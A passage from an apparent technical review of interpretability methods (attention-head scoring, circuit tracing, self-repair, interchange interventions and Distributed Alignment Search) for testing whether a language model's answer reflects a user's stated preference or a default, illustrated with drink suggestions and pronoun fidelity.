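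On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the method's best result was on movie tags with Qwen2-7B, with 39.0% accuracy against 24.1% for the best rival. Zhang and colleagues also say that their method had the lowest error in predicting product ratings, but in their own results a rival did better with LLaMA-3-8B, and their method had the largest error of the four methods with Qwen2-7B.

These comparisons also don't include the unmodified model. A method can score higher than three others and still do worse than the unmodified model, so we can't conclude from the scores that amplifying the Preference Heads made the answers more personal.

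People judged 100 of the headlines against the user's profile. They preferred the new method in 40% of cases and the method that weakens the context in 34%, a difference of six headlines that could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 rated the new method's headlines higher on all five criteria. The gain was 0.30 points out of 5 for fitting the user's preferences, but 0.48 for relevance and 0.32 for fluency. The new method seems to have improved the headlines in general more than it tailored them to the user.

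### Do these heads carry preferences?

As a control, the researchers replaced the Preference Heads with the same number of random heads. They report that this consistently made results worse, though they give no figures. This result suggests that the score picks out heads that matter. But a head that helps the model write any headline would also matter and get a high score, because removing it makes the reference text harder to predict.

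The sets of top heads for different users hardly overlapped, which counts against this explanation because a head that helps with all text should appear in nearly every set. The researchers conclude that the model uses different heads for different users.

However, noise would produce the same pattern. If someone drew 20 of LLaMA-3-8B's 1,024 heads at random for each of two users, the two sets would share 0.4 heads on average. To rule this out, a researcher could split one user's texts in half and find the top heads for each half. If the pattern isn't noise, these two sets should overlap much more than sets from different users. The paper's stability check instead compares shorter and longer lists of top heads. If both lists come from one ranking, the longer list always contains the shorter one, however noisy the scores are.

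Other researchers have found attention heads that are involved in many styles. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified three heads in each of two models that contributed most to six personas, including a humorous one and a sycophantic one. Steering at those heads strengthened the persona. The model adopts these personas on instruction, and they are not a user's preferences, so the results are compatible. But they make it less obvious that each user's style would need its own heads.

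Swapping heads between users would be a better control than using random heads. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers models with a direction extracted from each user's feedback, found, with 40 simulated users, that a user's own direction worked better than other users' directions. A researcher could similarly amplify one user's Preference Heads while the model writes for another user. If the second user's headlines improve just as much, the heads are not specific to the first user.

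### A stricter score

The objection about general writing ability also suggests a better score. A researcher can remove the head twice, once with the user's profile in the input and once without it, and take the difference:

$$D(h) = \big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h},x,u,y)-\mathcal{L}(M,x,u,y)\big] - \big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h},x,\varnothing,y)-\mathcal{L}(M,x,\varnothing,y)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means no profile. The first bracket is the Preference Contribution Score for one example. The second is how much the head helps when the model has no information about the user.

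Here are invented losses for two heads:

| | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Head A removed | 2.30 | 2.69 |
| Head B removed | 2.12 | 2.41 |

Head A has a higher Preference Contribution Score than head B, 0.30 against 0.12. But removing head A has almost as large an effect without the profile, 0.29, so its stricter score is only 0.01. Removing head B has little effect without the profile, so its stricter score is 0.11. Head A would rank first under the original method, although it probably just helps the model write.

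In the full model, the profile lowers the loss by 0.40. Without head B, it lowers the loss by only 0.29, so the head accounts for 0.11 of the profile's 0.40 benefit. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this benefit one token at a time to find the words that depend most on the user. The stricter score is the average fall in the benefit when a researcher removes a head, so a tester could compute it for the word "sparkling" alone.

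Even under the stricter score, a head that copies words from any earlier text would score well without representing anything about the user, because a profile gives it more to copy. The profile's topics could also inflate the score. Romanova and colleagues found that most of the apparent benefit of a reader's own history came from its topics, so a stranger's profile on the same topics would be a better comparison than an empty one.

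Scoring the choice rather than the text would also help. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each component raises a target behaviour's advantage over an alternative. For the cocktail, this advantage could be the log-probability of an alcohol-free drink minus that of an alcoholic one. A head that makes both drinks more likely by the same factor would then score zero.

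The researchers' tasks did not involve individual users' preferences. In one task, models had to answer from a document that contradicted what they had learned in training. But the researchers often found that some components made the target answer more likely while others made it less likely in the same run, and sometimes changing one component reversed the outcome. An assistant that suggests gin to someone who doesn't drink may therefore have represented the preference but been influenced more strongly by components that favoured gin.

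### A default as a circuit

A default answer can come from a *circuit*, a set of connected components in the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions by default. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, many of them interpretable. They used the copy to graph which features affect which others, then tested the graphs by turning features up or down in the original model.

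When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of such a person. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant turn these on, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

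The researchers then turned up the known-name features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and many effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

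The circuit can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-name features were active, which seems to have weakened the default refusal even though the model couldn't answer correctly. When the researchers reduced the activity of those features enough, the model declined to answer.

A similar circuit for the remark about alcohol might look like this:

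1. When a user asks for a cocktail and has said nothing about themselves, features for spirits become active and push the model towards gin or rum.
2. After "I do not drink alcohol", features for "this user does not drink" become active and inhibit the features for spirits.
3. Turning the new features down brings back the gin, even though the remark is still in the input. Turning them up without the remark makes the cocktail alcohol-free.
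4. "My sister does not drink" has no such effect.

The fourth condition guards against a failure like the one with Karpathy. A cruder circuit that inhibited spirits whenever someone mentioned not drinking would pass the first three conditions.

For the lunch request, a graph could help where deleting the remark does not. If the "does not drink" features are active but do not connect to "sparkling", the water probably came from the default alone. If they connect strongly to it, the remark probably contributed, even if the model would have suggested water anyway. Because the graph describes the approximate copy, the researcher would still have to test the connection in the real model.

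### When other parts take over

That test has a further problem. After a researcher removes one component, others may compensate, which is known as *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late groups of neurons that normally lower the score of the most likely answer also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's raw score.

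Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs when single heads are removed on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared a head's *direct effect*, the amount it adds by itself to the right token's raw score, with the drop in that score after the head is removed. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, other parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the right token even became more likely after the removal.

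Some self-repair happens without backups, because the model rescales the running total to a standard size before it picks a token. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. The amplification is greatest when researchers replace the head's output with zeros, which is one reason Rushing and Nanda advise against doing so.

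The clearest example of backup heads is in GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help it write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 in raw score, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A method that tests heads one at a time, such as the Preference Contribution Score, could therefore give scores close to zero to both a head that carries a preference and its backup.

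Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the importance of each of the other heads before and after removing the first three, and looking for heads whose importance has grown. This identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

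Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the compensating parts lie dormant. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect. They then reduced this signal in steps, rather than only deleting it. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, but 68 of the 81 components they tested responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. On this account, most of the compensating parts are *counterweights* that oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal removes their opposition too.

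This fits how models behave without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added.

The two accounts differ on whether ablation hides a cause. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the raw score of "sparkling", and removing it lowers the score by 0.3. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.7 and stopped when the head was removed, then the head's net effect was 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly. If instead there was pre-emption, with a backup adding 0.7 only after the removal, then the head supplied the full 1.0 in the original run, and the ablation hides most of its contribution.

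### A hidden cause in the lunch answer

Backups and defaults can hide the same cause together. In this invented example, a head that carries the remark about alcohol adds 5 to the lead in raw score of alcohol-free drinks over alcoholic ones. When a researcher removes it, a backup restores 70% of that. The table gives the share of alcohol-free answers:

| | Cocktail | Lunch |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | 5% | 90% |
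| Remark, intact model | 88% | 99.9% |
| Remark, head removed, no backup | 5% | 90% |
| Remark, head removed, with backup | 62% | 99.7% |

For the cocktail, the backup makes the head look less important than it was, but the drop from 88% to 62% is still easy to see. At lunch, removing the head changes only about two answers in a thousand, so anyone who only counted answers would conclude that the head had nothing to do with the water.

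A researcher who can read the raw scores has an advantage, because they can see in a single run that the lead of alcohol-free drinks falls by 1.5 for both requests. They could also compare the leads with and without the remark, which would show the full difference of 5. But if the backup restored everything, removing the head would leave even the lead unchanged.

The example also assumes that the effects of the remark and the default add together. In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, one group of features inhibits another. If the remark similarly inhibited the model's usual reasons for suggesting water and supplied an equally strong reason, the lead could be the same with and without the remark, in which case even the raw scores wouldn't reveal the pre-emption.

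A researcher can deal with backups by removing them together with the suspected heads. Removing more heads is more likely to damage the model in general, so the researcher should also remove the same heads in a conversation without the remark. If wine appears only in the conversation with the remark, those heads probably carried the preference, but if it appears in both, the model may just have become worse at choosing drinks. A less drastic option is to replace the heads' output with what they produce in a matching conversation where the user does drink, which is a form of interchange intervention.

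## Swapping internal states: the case of pronouns

Pronouns are a good test case for interchange interventions because a text can state one pronoun for a person while a stereotype suggests another. If a text calls a technician "they" and the model later writes "he", the model has probably used a default. If the text also says "he", the model's "he" could come from either the text or the default.

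The experiments below concern people described in a text, not the assistant's user. Models may handle facts about their users differently, so we learn more from these experiments about the method than about personalisation.

### What the answers alone could show

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, studied the problem through behaviour. They generated over 5 million short texts and used samples of them to test 37 model variants. A simplified item looks like this:

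> The technician was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful; she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.

The right answer is "they", and people filled in such blanks correctly 99.8% of the time. A single sentence about another person with a different pronoun lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

A wrong answer can repeat the customer's pronoun or use the pronoun the model would choose for a technician without any context. If both pronouns are "he", the answer doesn't show which happened, so the researchers left those cases out. One of the two explanations fitted 74–93% of the remaining errors.

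Correct answers were also ambiguous. The first pronoun in these texts is always the right one, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating it, without keeping track of who is who. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) later tested Llama 3.1 8B on texts that mentioned a second person. It was right 97% of the time when the stated pronoun was "they", but only 33% for "he" and 24% for "she". A model that answered "they" to almost everything would produce the same pattern, so the high score for "they" could reflect a default rather than skill.

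### How to swap part of an internal state

An interchange intervention uses two texts, the *base* and the *source*. Suppose the base is the item above, and the source is a similar text in which the technician is "she" and there is no customer. The researcher then:

1. runs the model on the source and saves its activations at one layer, at the token where it is about to answer;
2. runs the model on the base as far as the same layer and token;
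3. replaces some or all of the base's activations with the saved ones;
4. lets the remaining layers finish, and checks which pronoun the model gives.

Replacing all the activations would probably change the answer to "she", but it would also copy everything else the model had computed about the source. The researcher wants to copy only the technician's pronoun. This is difficult because a property is usually spread over many activations, and each activation contributes to many properties.

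*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) deals with this by rotating the activations first. A rotation turns the list of numbers into another list of the same length, in which each new number is a mixture of the old ones. DAS swaps some of the new numbers and then reverses the rotation:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-m) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the two lists of activations, $R$ is the rotation, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which numbers to swap. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry.

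For example, suppose there are only two activations, (3, 1) in the base and (2, 4) in the source. The pronoun depends on their difference, and the verb's tense depends on their sum. Copying either activation alone would change both the sum and the difference. But a 45-degree rotation turns the two activations into their sum and difference, apart from a scaling factor. The researcher can then copy the source's difference, −2, and keep the base's sum, 4. Reversing the rotation gives (1, 3), which has the source's pronoun and the base's tense.

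DAS learns the rotation from examples. It tries a swap, compares the model's answer with the one the researcher's hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answer more likely. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many numbers to swap. The directions it swaps form a *subspace* of the activations.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer after the swap. With three possible pronouns, random guessing would score about 0.33.

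### Three mechanisms at once

Trinley and colleagues studied ten open models from 2024 and 2025 and considered three mechanisms:

- **Binding.** The model retrieves the pronoun that the text connects with the technician.
- **Stereotype.** The model uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation.
- **Recency.** The model repeats the latest pronoun.

They measured each model's stereotypes by asking for a pronoun when the text stated none. OLMo 2 1B chose "he" for nearly every occupation, including nurse and secretary. Their term "stereotype" therefore means what this report calls a default answer.

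They built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 items each. In each dataset, two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one. For example, if the source calls the technician "she", binding and recency both predict "she", while a male stereotype predicts "he".

The separation is less clean than this suggests. In the paper's examples, each source contains only one pronoun, so the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one. In two of the three examples, the pronoun the researchers list for recency appears only in the base.

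DAS was run on six of the ten models and could change the answer through each mechanism in all six. At the best layer for each mechanism, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. After full training on the diagnostic datasets, 53 of the 54 scores were better than guessing. No mechanism was strongest in every model.

To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers fitted a formula to all ten models:

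$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,[a=g] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s]$$

Here $a$ is a possible answer, and $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns predicted by binding, recency and stereotype. Each bracket is 1 if its two pronouns match and 0 otherwise. Binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have three, one for each pronoun.

Suppose binding predicts "they" with a weight of 0.5, recency predicts "she" with a weight of 2, and stereotype predicts "he" with a weight of 1. A softmax converts these weights into probabilities of 14% for "they", 63% for "she" and 23% for "he". The model would usually answer "she", the customer's pronoun, although all three mechanisms affect the probabilities.

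The paper says this mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of model behaviour. That figure measures how similar the predicted probabilities are to the actual ones, not how often the formula correctly predicts the model's answer. It can be high even when the formula gets the model's most likely answer wrong. If the actual probabilities of three answers were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the formula predicted 40%, 50% and 10%, the similarity would still be about 97%.

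The researchers report how well the formula fits without each mechanism:

| Mechanisms in the formula | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.915 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Without binding | 0.915 | 0.934 | 0.975 |
| Without recency | 0.871 | 0.920 | 0.928 |
| Without stereotype | 0.859 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
| Binding only | 0.700 | 0.889 | 0.959 |

Of the combinations they report, binding alone gave the worst fit in eight of the ten models. They conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that the stated pronoun contributes little. But binding has only one of the formula's seven weights, which puts it at a disadvantage. For OLMo 2 13B, the formula fits better without binding, although the full formula could have matched that fit with a binding weight of zero. Differences of about 0.02 may therefore come from the fitting procedure.

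The mixture also doesn't test the subspaces that DAS found, because the researchers collected its data by copying all the activations at a chosen layer, without a rotation.

### The stated pronoun and the stereotype overlap

Finding a subspace for each mechanism doesn't show that the subspaces are different. To test this, Trinley and colleagues took the rotation they had trained for each mechanism and tried it on all three datasets without further training. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

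| Rotation trained for | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree | Binding and recency agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The rotations for binding and stereotype succeed and fail on the same datasets, while the one for recency behaves differently. The researchers saw this pattern in most of the models and concluded that binding and stereotype have overlapping subspaces.

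The method separated the latest pronoun from the other two fairly well, but it largely failed to separate the stated pronoun from the default. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to tell a stated preference from a default answer.

One possible reason is that the model stores the technician's pronoun as a single piece of information, taken from the text if the text states it and from the stereotype otherwise. Changing that information would change the answer in both cases. The scores don't prove this, because two different subspaces could produce similar scores. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would test it more directly.

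Evidence from attention heads partly supports a shared mechanism. The researchers looked for heads that copy the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and for heads that copy the latest pronoun. They argue that both binding and stereotype rely on the first kind. In OLMo 2 1B, ablating 11 of these heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the heads made almost no difference.

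In most models, the copying of recent pronouns was spread over more heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, ablating just one of these heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The researchers take this as evidence that the two kinds of copying compete. But in their example test item, the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one, so both kinds should lead to the same answer, and it isn't obvious why removing one would help. Each of these tests also used only 50 items.

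A researcher could find out where the pronoun information came from by swapping activations earlier in the text. The activations at the word "they" in the base can carry the stated pronoun before the model selects one. If replacing those activations with ones from "she" changes the pronoun information at the answer, that information came at least partly from the text.

### More than one explanation can fit

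Even a perfect swapping score may not identify a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. You can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking whether only the first or only the second is true.

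The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against every group of neurons in the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. A different approach, finding a part of the network that can do the task alone and then interpreting it, produced 45,543 explanations.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

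These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to larger ones. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks, up to about four. A language model learns many tasks, which might leave less room for alternatives. But they argue that someone would have to show that the problem disappears at a larger scale.

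Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's pronouns, but less satisfying for a user who asks whether the assistant used their preference, because two explanations could predict the same answers and give different causes for them. Trinley and colleagues similarly accept that some other single mechanism might explain their results as well as the mixture does.

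### When the search finds too much

DAS searches for a rotation that makes the hypothesis succeed, so it matters how easily the search could succeed when the hypothesis is false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task if they may use any reversible transformation of the activations, not just a rotation.

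In practice, they found matches even in networks that didn't solve the task. They used texts in which one person gives something to another, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible transformation, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With only linear transformations, the scores followed the models' actual ability more closely.

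Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such a match can count as an implementation of the algorithm in a minimal sense and still be a poor explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system does with new inputs. For example, a child who has learned to judge whether two faces show the same expression by using a general idea of sameness should also be able to compare two arrows.

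Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they tested a flexible transformation on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. For pronouns, a researcher could train the rotation on some occupations and test it on others.

Trinley and colleagues used only rotations, so the proof about unrestricted transformations doesn't apply to their results. But simple transformations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia 1B sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and tested the hypothesis that a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are", which is true of neither English nor the model. Yet swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb much more likely when they used a transformation only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

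The sum and difference from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose the first activation is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second is −1 in both sentences, and later layers write a plural verb if it is above zero. The base sentence is about a man, so its activations are (−2, −1), and the source is about a woman, so its activations are (2, −1). If we copy the source's sum, 1, and keep the base's difference, −1, we get (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The swap has made the verb depend on the person's gender, although it doesn't when the model runs normally.

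In this example, a rotation is enough because the gap between −2 and 2 is large. If the values were −1 and 1, the same swap would give (0, 0), which is not quite enough. A transformation that can also stretch the activations would still succeed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can produce such *parasite features* too, though under stricter conditions.

Researchers who restrict themselves to rotations may also miss a mechanism that the model represents in a more complicated way. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations fail to find a step where it carries the one. The slightly more flexible transformation appeared to find this step, but when the researchers removed the two directions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair might hide some of the directions' importance, but the researchers had another reason to doubt the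 result. In a genuine feature, the direction that separates sums with a carry from those without should line up with the direction that changes the answer, and here the two were different.

Researchers could apply both checks to the pronoun subspaces. They could also train a rotation for an absurd hypothesis, for example that the customer's mood determines the technician's pronoun. If that rotation scored as well as the one for binding, the binding score would be much less convincing.

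### The same design for a stated preference

To adapt the experiment to an assistant's user, a researcher could replace the occupation with a meal and the pronoun with a drink. The request might be, "Should I have wine, beer or sparkling water with the roast?" If the default answer is wine, these two conversations separate the three mechanisms:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First remark | "I do not drink alcohol." | "I only like beer." |
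| Second remark | "My sister only likes beer." | "My sister does not drink alcohol." |
| Stated preference predicts | Sparkling water | Beer |
| Latest remark predicts | Beer | Sparkling water |
| Default predicts | Wine | Wine |

The researcher would train a rotation to find the part of the internal state that represents the user's preference, then swap that part from the source into the base. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from sparkling water to beer. To test the default separately, they would need sources with another meal, such as pizza, for which the default might be beer.

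The rotation should then work for meals and wordings that weren't in the training data, and ideally for other requests. If the rotation captures what the user drinks, swapping that part of the internal state should also affect whether the assistant puts Marsala in a tiramisu. As a control, the researcher could try to train a rotation that makes a preference for short emails determine the drink.

The overlap between binding and stereotype suggests that the assistant may store "what this user drinks" in the same place whether it learned this from the remark or assumed it. A swap at the point where it picks the drink would then show that it uses this information, but not where the information came from. To find out, the researcher would also have to replace the activations at the remark with those from an unrelated remark and check whether the stored information changes.

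The two swaps together could help with the sparkling water at lunch, where the default and the preference lead to the same suggestion. The first swap might show that the stored information depends on the remark, and the second might show that changing this information to "only likes beer" changes the drink the assistant suggests. This resembles the chain of dependence that Lewis used to deal with pre-emption. But the second swap replaces one preference with another. If the researcher instead swapped in activations from a conversation with no stated preference, the assistant might still suggest water by default, and pre-emption would remain possible.
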